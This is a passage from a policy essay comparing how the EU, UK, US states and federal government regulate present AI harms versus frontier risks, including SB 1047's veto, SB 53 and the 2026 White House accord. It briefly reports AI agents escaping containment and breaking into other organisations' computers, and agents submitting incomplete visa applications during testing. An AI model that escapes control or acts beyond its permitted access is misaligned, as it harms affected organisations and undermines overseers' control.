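People outside the Commission are already arguing about how to divide the enforcement staff. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that works on catastrophic risk, wants regulators to concentrate on the few companies that build the most capable models. Lázaro Cabrera fears crowding out in the other direction. In Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, she warns the Commission against putting all its enforcement resources into cybersecurity and loss of control just because those risks are in the headlines.

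Both treat the office's enforcement staff as a shared and limited resource, and I see no reason to think they are wrong. They disagree about which way staff are shifting, and after a summer in which agents escaped, a shift towards frontier risk seems more likely.

### Britain's separate institute

Britain put frontier risk in a separate institution from the start. In 2023 the government set up the AI Safety Institute, a research body inside the technology ministry and not a regulator, to test advanced models and study their dangers. Its early plans included societal harms such as biased outputs, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, but on serious risks with security implications.

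The UK's AI Security Institute has far more people for this work than the EU's AI Office. In August 2025 it had about 250 staff, around 90 of them technical, according to Transformer, while the AI Office's safety unit has about 40, most of them technical. The institute began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. It also recruits for specific dangers, including chemical and biological ones. Its job advert *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio* (2026) describes the institute as the largest and best-funded team in the world for understanding advanced AI risks, though employers have an incentive to present themselves favourably when recruiting.

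The decision to drop bias probably doesn't explain this, because the institute was already much larger than its European counterpart while bias was still within its remit. In December 2024, two months before the change, Voss put the institute's staff at over 150 and complained that Britain already had five times the EU's capacity for overseeing AI. The institute grew by perhaps another hundred people by August 2025, but that growth doesn't show that people moved across from work on bias.

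Transformer gives more ordinary reasons for the difference. The institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs and can pay more than the usual civil service rates. Ian Hogarth, its chair, says the government deliberately freed it from much of the normal bureaucracy. The Commission could copy some of this without giving up any of its rules on software used in hiring.

At least two people also left the AI Office in Brussels for the British institute in London in 2025, though one researcher, Friederike Grosse-Holz, moved the other way. The AI Office competes for specialists in dangerous capabilities with other employers that work on frontier models, especially the companies that build them.

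### What a separate institution gains and loses

A separate institute protects specialists from being reassigned. If a scandal over AI-generated intimate images breaks in the same week as a containment failure, the head of the AI Office may have to choose where to send people. The head of the British institute wouldn't face that choice, because other regulators are responsible for the images. The institute and those regulators still compete for money, but at the finance ministry, which decides how much each body gets.

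The drawback is that the people who understand frontier models best have no power over the companies that build them, because Britain still has no law on these models. If the institute found that an unreleased model gave dangerously good advice on making a pathogen, it could tell the developer and warn ministers, but it couldn't order the company to delay the release. The AI Office, by contrast, could take the model off the European market.

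An institute without powers can still learn a lot, as Britain's early access to Anthropic's Mythos model showed. But that access depended on Anthropic's consent, and a company that expects bad results can refuse.

Separating the two kinds of work also disadvantages people suffering present harms. When bias comes from a general-purpose model, the British regulators for equality and data protection mostly deal with the employers and firms that use the model. The institute has the staff to examine the model itself, but the government has told it to concentrate on other things. The AI Office can at least ask the same developer about both bias and catastrophic risk.

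Britain still has not passed a law on frontier models, even though it has no AI-specific law on hiring or credit that would take up legislators' time, and its well-funded institute for frontier risk has no duty to work on bias. Something other than rules about present harms must therefore be delaying a frontier law there, perhaps the government's ambition to lead the world in developing AI.

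## Were present-harm arguments used to defeat frontier-risk bills in the United States?

California's legislature passed a strict bill on frontier models in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. One of his objections was that the bill ignored how people use an AI system, which is the usual basis for judging risk in laws on hiring and credit. A present-harm argument may therefore have helped defeat the bill.

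### What SB 1047 required

Senate Bill 1047, written by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required developers, before training began, to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a protocol for testing whether it could cause "critical harm". That included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

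The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, or from using it internally for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance. It therefore dealt with internal deployment much more directly than the EU AI Act does. Developers would have needed an independent audit every year from 2026, and the state's Attorney General could have sued those who broke the rules.

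The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, or 54 in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. Supporters were six votes short in the Assembly, so Newsom's decision was very likely to be final.

### A use-based objection to a model-based bill

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill ignored "whether an AI system is deployed in high-risk environments", makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. He wrote that it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. The EU's list of high-risk uses and Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination use similar criteria to classify AI systems, and the law firm Covington & Burling noted the message's resemblance to the Colorado law.

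Suppose a company spends $200 million training a model, and a shop uses it to answer questions about deliveries. This use is low-risk by Newsom's test, so strict standards seem excessive. But SB 1047 would have put no duties on the shop. It would have required the developer to find out whether the model could help someone attack a power grid, which doesn't depend on how the shop uses it.

Newsom also wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as large ones, so a law on large models alone could give the public a "false sense of security". That is possible, but it would justify adding a law on small models rather than vetoing the one on large models.

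Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and thought the state might have to act without Congress. He objected to the form of the law and did not write that discrimination matters more than catastrophe. His objection therefore supports the middle version of the crowding-out claim better than the idea that present harms simply came first. Laws regulating how AI is used gave him a ready-made standard that a bill regulating models was bound to fail.

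The message also slightly supports the false-reassurance idea. Newsom noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" from AI in the previous 30 days, many of them about deepfakes. These let him reject SB 1047 and still present himself as someone who regulates AI. But one of them, SB 896, requires the state's emergency office to analyse the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, so the list was not only about present harms.

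### Lofgren's letter

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, made the present-harm argument far more openly. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August 2024, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she said that SB 1047 "seems heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks". She thought it largely ignored demonstrable risks, including misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses.

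She gave more space to other objections. She argued that tests for dangerous capabilities were too undeveloped to base liability on, and that developers would stop releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, if they could be liable for what other people did with them. She also said companies might leave California. Her district includes part of Silicon Valley. In her summary, she worried most about the state's innovation economy. She asked the legislature to set the bill aside for further study, not to add protections against discrimination.

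Lofgren and seven other California Democrats wrote to Newsom on 15 August, according to a later letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats. They repeated the complaint that the bill neglected demonstrable risks, and The Nation (2024) quoted this complaint in an article attacking their arguments. Business groups also used Lofgren's criticism. CalChamber (2024), the news service of the California Chamber of Commerce, reported it as part of its own campaign against the bill, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* cited her letter.

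In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) replied that Congress often combines proposals into one large package, but California usually considers them one at a time, and nobody there expects a single bill to deal with every harm. He listed nine other bills then before the legislature, on subjects such as deepfakes, discrimination and election misinformation, and said he supported his colleagues' work on these problems. He added that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 were also fighting some or all of those bills.

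Wiener denied that his bill was about extinction. He said it dealt with dangers such as new pathogens and attacks on the electric grid, which President Biden's 2023 executive order had also covered.

Lofgren may have influenced Newsom. On 17 September he told a conference that he was weighing which risks from AI were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, the same contrast she had drawn. His veto message also shares a phrase with her letter, "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", but he used it to describe federal work on national-security risks, not to contrast biological weapons with discrimination. Lofgren welcomed the veto in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), where she talked about empirical data and the need for federal action.

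### What else was pushing Newsom towards a veto?

At the September conference, Newsom talked mostly about California's lead in AI. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). He feared the bill would have a "chilling effect", partly on developers of open models. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, had been raising that concern since May.

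The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter thezvi that the bill's chances on the betting site Polymarket fell from 46% to 20% that day. So bettors thought the bill was unlikely to succeed twelve days before Newsom published his objection about high-risk uses.

Companies also lobbied hard. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that Google and Facebook together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state on this bill and dozens of other policies in the first half of 2024. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's 2021 campaign against his recall. Newsom told the newspaper that the outcome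 of a bill like this depends on how persuasive the last person on the phone was, but none of this proves that donors or lobbyists changed his mind.

Business groups also made the use-based argument to Newsom before he made it himself. Three weeks before the veto, the California Chamber of Commerce's *CA SB 1047 Veto Request Coalition* (2024) criticised the bill for regulating the development of technology "instead of the implementation and uses of it". The letter also complained that equating size with risk made the bill both too broad and too narrow, since cheaper models could cause critical harm unchecked. Newsom's veto message contains both points. They were common in the debate, so he could have got them elsewhere, but this letter came from an employers' lobby, not from people campaigning against biased hiring software.

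In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), eight industry and free-market groups similarly argued that the state should punish people who misuse AI instead of regulating how companies develop it. They called the catastrophic harms "entirely theoretical". Yet two of the signatories also fought rules on harmful uses when legislators proposed them. NetChoice had sued to block a California law on children's online privacy, and the Los Angeles Times reports that NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed a 2024 bill against addictive social media feeds for minors.

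Mowshowitz, who supported SB 1047, doubts that Newsom meant what he wrote. If Newsom's objection was that the bill left out small models, adding them should have made him more willing to sign it. Mowshowitz thinks it would have made a veto more likely, and he is surely right, since Newsom had just been worrying about the burden on smaller developers. Mowshowitz suggests that the real reasons were harm to the industry, successful lobbying or Newsom's presidential ambitions.

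Mowshowitz also argues that use-based rules can't prevent catastrophe, because once anyone can download a dangerous model, a law against harmful uses won't stop a terrorist or a hostile government. This is a good argument against Newsom's policy, but it doesn't show that he was insincere. People often sincerely hold mistaken views about policy, and Mowshowitz allows that Newsom might have been confused. He also found one person, the policy writer Dean Ball, who took at least some of Newsom's explanation at face value.

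Some people who worried about the present harms Lofgren named supported SB 1047. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose members fear that AI will copy their voices and faces, backed the bill. After the veto, a spokesperson said that people were already experiencing the dangers of AI and that regulation was urgent to avoid "inevitable catastrophes". Economic Security California Action, an economic justice group, co-sponsored the bill.

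### California's bias bill failed that summer too

California's main bill on AI discrimination did worse than SB 1047, whereas we would expect it to have done better if present harms had been crowding out frontier risk there. The discrimination bill, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 2930, covered software that makes or heavily influences decisions about jobs, housing, education, credit and similar matters. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) explains that developers would have had to assess such software for discrimination before supplying it, and every year afterwards. If they found a reasonable risk of discrimination, they could not supply the software until they had reduced that risk. New York City's hiring law, by comparison, doesn't require anyone to act on a bad audit.

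The legislature's appropriations committees approved both bills on 15 August. They approved AB 2930 only after limiting it to employment, which they did to save money, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Pared to Employment Acts* (2024). The narrower bill never got its final vote. It went to the inactive file about fifteen minutes before the session ended on 31 August, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024).

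By then SB 1047 had already passed both chambers. In the hypothetical legislature with ten slots, the frontier bill got a slot and the bias bill didn't. There is no sign that either bill displaced the other, but if one did, the frontier bill displaced the bias bill.

### A year later Newsom signed a model-based law

Newsom signed Wiener's next frontier bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. In an analysis of an earlier draft, the California State Assembly called the bill narrower than SB 1047 and described a "light-touch" approach based on transparency.

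| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Model too risky | No release, and almost no internal use | The developer's own framework decides |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes, from 2026 | No |
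| Ability to shut the model down | Yes, before training starts | No |

Like SB 1047, SB 53 doesn't consider whether a model is used in a high-risk setting. It can cover a frontier model that a shop uses to answer delivery questions, but it doesn't cover small specialised models. Newsom's main objections to SB 1047 therefore also apply to SB 53, which he signed. The two bills differed mostly in how much they demanded of developers, so the burden on industry explains the veto better than any commitment to use-based rules.

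Other things had changed by 2025. Newsom had wanted rules based on evidence, and SB 53 followed recommendations published that June by an expert group he had convened. The models were also more capable. He might honestly have come to accept the form of law he had criticised, but if so, his earlier preference for use-based rules did little to prevent it.

The fate of Bauer-Kahan's 2025 bill on automated decisions, AB 1018, makes that preference look weaker still. The bill addressed the issues Newsom had accused SB 1047 of ignoring. It would have required companies to check software used in jobs, finance and housing for bias, and given people a right to appeal. It passed the Assembly and two Senate committees, but Bauer-Kahan held it over to the following year in the last hours of the session. CalMatters (2025) reports that this would allow more time for talks with Newsom and more than 70 opponents.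 Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) says that the technology industry's concerns helped stop the bill. California had a new model-based law by the end of 2025, but its major use-based bill was still pending.

### Dean Ball's different complaint

Ball had criticised SB 1047, but he thought laws against AI discrimination were a worse way to regulate frontier models. His essay *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, is about bills modelled on Colorado's. These bills required companies to write an impact assessment before using an AI system for important decisions. The assessment sets out how the company will use the system and whom it might disadvantage.

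Ball accepts that a check before launch can make sense for a bank. A simple model trained on the bank's old loan records may learn from decades in which banks turned women away. The bank knows what the software is for, and the project is already expensive, so the check adds relatively little to the cost.

He then imagines a dentist who asks a frontier model to help with her paperwork. Within a minute it has automated most of her forms, built a statistical model of what treatment her patients will need, and proposed new prices. Those prices could affect a protected group, such as older patients, so she probably has to write an assessment. The assessment must state the system's purpose and intended uses, but she doesn't yet know what it can do. She would need to use it to find out, and she can't use it until she has completed the assessment.

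The developer would also have paperwork, because its product might be used in such decisions. Ball expects large firms to centralise their use of AI in response and forbid employees to experiment, which would slow adoption and weaken American frontier companies. He wants these laws to completely exempt models like the one behind ChatGPT and to apply only to intentional discrimination.

One reader objected that a dentist is irresponsible if she lets a system she doesn't understand reorganise her business, and that some check is reasonable. The objection is fair, but it doesn't justify the particular form she has to fill in.

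Ball's argument supports the view that laws written with hiring and credit in mind can fit frontier models badly, but it doesn't show that those laws stopped anyone from writing better ones. He worries mainly about slow adoption rather than catastrophe, and an exemption alone would leave frontier models with fewer rules than before. But he may have had a replacement in mind. A reply to a reader in Hyperdimensional, apparently by Ball, suggests a national law, similar to California's later SB 53, that would require developers to have safety policies and would partly standardise them.

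### Colorado's law from 2024 to 2026

The law behind Ball's complaint, Colorado's SB 24-205, never took effect in its original form. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024. It required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, with impact assessments and risk-management plans. It grew partly out of Bauer-Kahan's work in California. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, her AB 2930, Colorado's law and a failed Connecticut bill all descended from an earlier California proposal, AB 331.

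Polis complained about the law's "complex compliance regime" when he signed it, and asked legislators to simplify it before it took effect in early 2026. According to Hyperdimensional's *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*, a task force then met for months with companies and campaigners. In January 2025 the task force reported agreement on a few minor changes and "firm disagreement" on the important questions, such as how much an AI system must contribute to a decision before the law applies.

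Ball counted ten other states that were considering or expecting similar rules that year, and warned that these rules could soon become the American standard. But Virginia's governor vetoed his state's version, as CSIS's *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed* discusses. In an August 2025 special session, Colorado's legislature postponed its law to the end of June 2026, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with the narrower, notice-based SB 26-189.

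Colorado is the best American example of a present-harm law that took up a lot of legislators' time. They passed it, argued about it, delayed it and rewrote it over two years. But this would count as crowding out only if a serious frontier bill in Colorado had failed because legislators had no time for it. The law's opponents, who were businesses and later the federal government, also objected to strict AI rules in general and did not ask Colorado to deal with biological weapons instead.

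### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a frontier bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

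As first passed, the bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed this ban and brought the law closer to SB 53. New York therefore gave up much the same duty that California had lost with SB 1047. The change again made the law easier for developers to accept, and it did not help job applicants or borrowers.

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, its own law on frontier models.

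All three states had already passed laws against present harms. California had passed laws on deepfakes in 2024. New York had required makers of AI companions, chatbots designed to act as friends or partners, to respond when users show signs of suicidal thinking. Illinois had passed a law in 2024, effective January 2026, that made it a civil rights violation for employers to use AI that discriminates.

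It would be odd for these states to lead on frontier laws if work on present harms prevented such laws. The pattern shows that a state can pass a present-harm law and still have the time and votes to pass a frontier law soon afterwards. It doesn't prove that one kind of law helped the other, because legislatures that like to regulate technology will probably pass both.

### The moratorium that united both camps

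In 2025 Congress nearly stopped states from enforcing either kind of law. The House of Representatives passed a budget bill in May that would have blocked most state AI regulation for ten years. Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, opposed this moratorium, as did Encode, a youth-led group that had co-sponsored SB 1047.

Concern about children was important in the Senate. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had negotiated a shorter moratorium with exceptions for child-safety laws, but she abandoned the deal because she thought it still left children unprotected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since many senators joined in once the deal had collapsed. Blackburn's concern about a present harm helped keep state frontier laws possible, and Newsom signed SB 53 three months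 later.

A federal law could split this alliance. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also asked officials to propose a federal law that would override many state AI laws, but not those on child safety. Such a law could satisfy Blackburn and Common Sense Media while cancelling SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Frontier laws would then lose allies because legislators had dealt with a present harm separately. That would be much closer to crowding out than anything that happened to SB 1047.

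## Did widening the term "AI safety" weaken work on catastrophic risk?

Marsha Blackburn's concern about children helped preserve state laws on frontier AI in 2025. But concern about bias may have had the opposite effect in Washington, because officials who dislike diversity policies could come to see everything called "AI safety" as part of the same programme.

That is the politicisation argument. A separate worry, dilution, is that if "AI safety" covers everything from biased loan decisions to human extinction, the term stops being useful for discussing extinction.

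Suppose a government spends £90 million of its £100 million AI safety budget on checking loan software. This dilutes funding for work on engineered viruses, even if every party supports the programme. If the government instead spends all the money testing whether models can help make biological weapons, there is no dilution, but a new minister might still cancel the programme because she associates "AI safety" with diversity training.

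### The quarrel over the word

*The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), an article on the news site Semafor, quotes Yudkowsky, who wants one name for the project of "having AIs not kill everyone" and another for making banks' AI lend fairly. It cites Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, who also asked for precision, saying that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes.

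The fear of politicisation came from someone who had attended a panel of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the White House. This person, whom Albergotti doesn't name, worried that grouping content moderation with bioweapons would make AI safety mean what conservatives call "woke AI". Google's Gemini model had already depicted America's founding fathers as Black, and advocates feared that such incidents hurt the whole safety movement. Mike Solana of the investment firm Founders Fund complained that the "confusion of terms" helped people "obsessed with the DEI stuff", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion.

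Yudkowsky suspected that people who work on bias were deliberately broadening the term "AI safety" to stop efforts to prevent human extinction. He called this a guess, and the article contains no evidence for it. Critics of extinction talk have usually said openly that they want less of it, so they had little reason to pursue that goal covertly by changing what the term means.

Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that the term had always been broad. She said that academic researchers and technology companies' trust and safety teams defined the problem first, and that Britain narrowed the definition in 2023 by setting up an institute for technical questions about future advanced AI. The United States kept the older meaning. She added that many of the broader issues, such as fraud against older people and young people's mental health,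 have some support in both parties.

Nelson is right about the written definitions of AI safety, but Yudkowsky is closer to how safety researchers used the term. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite an influential 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, which described the field's subject as "unintended and harmful behavior" from badly designed real-world systems. That could easily cover biased loan software. But they also find that safety researchers often treat work on bias or privacy as marginal. They want people to follow the definition in practice and judge each project by the harm it could prevent.

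If funders did compare harms in this way, a broad term would do little to weaken work on catastrophic risk. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini also point out that a field's boundaries affect who counts as an expert and who gets into political discussions. A broad term could therefore dilute that work in principle. For example, if a committee has ten seats for AI safety experts and gives five to people who study bias, only five are left for people who study weapons or loss of control.

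Albergotti, who sides with Yudkowsky and Aguirre on this, asks readers to imagine that the US agency for workplace safety also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions. He argues that no single organisation could do all of these things well. This is a good argument against giving one agency every task, but a government can use a broad term and still divide the work between agencies.

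### Bias and biological weapons in one order

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), set out eight principles. The first was that AI must be safe and secure, and the others included support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy. One section told the Labor Department to write guidance on discrimination for federal contractors that use AI in hiring, and told the housing department to write similar guidance on tenant-screening software.

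Another section gave the Commerce Department 90 days to make developers of the most capable models report what they were training, how they protected models from theft, and how the models did in tests for dangerous abilities. These included helping to make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and self-replication. Until officials chose a better threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure California later used, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequences.

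The frontier part of the order was among its most exact. If the broad agenda had diluted that part, it should have been vague, or agencies should have fallen behind on it. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a think-tank commentary on the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, calls the order "broad, sprawling" but counts biosecurity among the few issues on which it was specific. The tasks were also split between departments, with Commerce and Energy handling dangerous models and the Justice, Labor and housing departments handling most of the work on discrimination.

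A year later the White House (2024) announced that agencies had completed on schedule every action due by then, more than a hundred in all. This was the administration's favorable account of its own work, published a week before an election, but nothing suggests that the frontier tasks had to wait for the civil rights ones.

The order's revocation is better evidence for politicisation. President Trump revoked all of Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. According to CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces notes to the US Code, he did so in section 2(ggg) of a new order. That would be the 59th entry if the list is lettered (a) to (z), then (aa) to (zz), then from (aaa). Because Biden's order was one item in a long list, its revocation is little evidence of which part Trump disliked.

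His own order on AI, signed later that month, gives more of a clue. In it he attacked "ideological bias" and "engineered social agendas" in AI development, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*, which is close to what the unnamed attendee had feared ten months earlier. But the order was titled *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, so Trump also had an economic objection, and that objection would have applied to reporting duties on frontier models even if Biden had never mentioned equity.

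### What happened to the US institute

The Biden administration had also set up a US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards. Albergotti reports that the institute's mandate covered subjects ranging from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. If defining safety broadly was politically dangerous, the institute was at serious risk.

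In February 2025 the institute faced mass firings. The administration was dismissing probationary employees across the federal government, and Axios (2025) points out that most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was new. The firings therefore had little to do with the meaning of "safety". But the administration had made its attitude to the word clear. Vice President JD Vance had just told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety".

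The strongest evidence for politicisation dates from that spring. Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It’s Science*, relays a Wired report that, in new instructions to scientists who worked with the institute, NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". Whoever edited that list treated safety and fairness as parts of one agenda.

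In June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025), he complained that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". But the centre kept the job of testing models for national security threats, and the department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". A year earlier, Lofgren had used "demonstrable risks" to mean discrimination and deepfakes.

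The centre's tasks include neither fairness nor loss of control, although it must look for hidden malicious behaviour in systems from rival countries. It must also defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

Supporters of the institute disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission under another name. A month later, Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. Both descriptions fit the list of tasks, because the agency keeps the weapons testing but is now supposed to help industry compete.

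FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST has also dropped "safety" from the name of its wider group of outside partners. On this evidence, politicisation damaged the name more than it damaged tests for biological or cyber risk. Only the centre's budgets and staff lists from before and after the change could show how much testing it lost.

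### Would a narrow order have survived?

If Biden had signed two separate orders, one on civil rights and one on dangerous models, Trump would surely have revoked the first. His administration went on to support testing models for weapons risks, but it had reasons to dislike legally requiring companies to report to the government. The second order's tests would therefore most likely have survived without its reporting requirement, which is roughly what happened anyway.

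A new administration might have looked more kindly on a short order limited to national security. Its reporting duty would have rested on the Defense Production Act, a national defence law that Republicans have no obvious reason to dislike. The actual order contained the reporting duty but also referred to an earlier order called *Further Advancing Racial Equity*. This argument for a narrow order is plausible, but Vance's remark in Paris was about safety itself, not equity.

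The closest thing to a test is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), a report in the conservative Western Journal, quotes most of its wording. Each company agrees to monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and to make sure they don't hack other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an independent outside auditor assesses them, and a committee of the company's board oversees the arrangement.

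| | Biden's order (2023) | White House accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier dangers named | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, evading human control | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, models that hack other systems |
| Who receives the results of checks | The federal government | A committee of the company's own board |
| Binding on companies | Yes, for reporting | No |
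| Discrimination and civil rights | A full section | Not in any of the four layers |

The White House had taken up frontier risk again without the fairness agenda, much as people who wanted separate terms had hoped. The signatories promised to improve the "safety" of their systems, so the administration was no longer avoiding the word, which it had deleted from a list of skills eighteen months before.

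This doesn't show that frontier risk needed to be separated from other AI harms. The accord followed a summer in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, which gave any government a reason to act, whatever its views on diversity. The accord is also less demanding on frontier models than the order, which covered biased hiring as well. It has no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

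Tougher rules may follow. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law. On 4 October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to make recommendations. It has asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

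MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force is also considering compulsory incident reports. Clayton gave the example of Anthropic agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. If reporting becomes compulsory, incidents like these will have led the administration to bring back something like a duty it revoked in 2025.

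This work still includes present harms, too. The force's report must cover civil liberties as well as cybersecurity and standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. It must also consider the dangers of too much regulation. Two Democrats in Congress doubt that any of this will lead to enforceable protections.

### Four summits with a widening agenda

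The international AI summits are a better test of dilution, because their agenda widened from one to the next. Britain deliberately limited the first, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to the safety of the most advanced AI models, since other forums such as the G7 already dealt with most other questions about AI. According to CSIS, delegates discussed four kinds of risk: misuse, unexpected capabilities, "rogue AI" that escapes control, and the effects of AI's spread through society, including bias and job losses.

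Even that fourth topic didn't satisfy people who work on present harms. During the Bletchley summit they still argued that the focus on catastrophic risk was a distraction from those harms. Most of the civil society groups that came to London for the summit weren't invited to it and met at the British Library instead. In a speech at the US embassy on the first day, Vice President Kamala Harris described a man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "Is that not existential for him?"

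The organisers of the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. The Future of Life Institute's *Notes on the AI Seoul Summit* records a declaration by 27 countries and the European Union and voluntary safety commitments from 16 companies. The companies promised, among other things, to publish how they would handle severe risks from their most advanced models. But Semafor noted that far fewer people attended than at Bletchley, and took this as a sign that interest in safety was falling.

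Max Tegmark, the institute's president, thought this was no accident. In The Guardian's *Big Tech Has Distracted the World from the Existential Risk of AI* (2024), he argued that the industry was playing down the risk of extinction, which could delay strict regulation until it was too late. He compared the companies' lobbying to the tobacco industry's long campaign against regulation.

Tegmark is often cited in support of the crowding-out claim, but he did not blame people who campaign against bias. The Future of Life Institute reports him as saying that governments need to address both ongoing harms and escalating risks, and that they can. According to GZERO Media, he had earlier argued that people worried about losing control of AI must support those who warn about immediate harms, because they need them as allies. His institute acts on this view by working on a campaign to ban deepfakes,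 which is mentioned in the newsletter that describes his remarks in Seoul. Aguirre, who runs the same institute, wants separate names for separate problems, so someone can favor a narrow definition of "AI safety" and still support work on both kinds of problem.

AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* also makes the comparison with tobacco but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that tobacco companies asked for more research into harm they were already causing, while AI companies use a new tactic, drawing attention to threats that may never arrive. Tegmark's version is easier to test against the summits. If a broader agenda prevented strict regulation, the summit with the narrower agenda should have come closer to achieving it.

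Bletchley produced no binding rules either. Governments don't pass laws at such summits, whatever is on the agenda. The companies' promises in Seoul were at least as specific about frontier models as anything agreed at Bletchley. The EU AI Act, which also covers hiring software, created binding duties for such models. Ministers gave it their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened.

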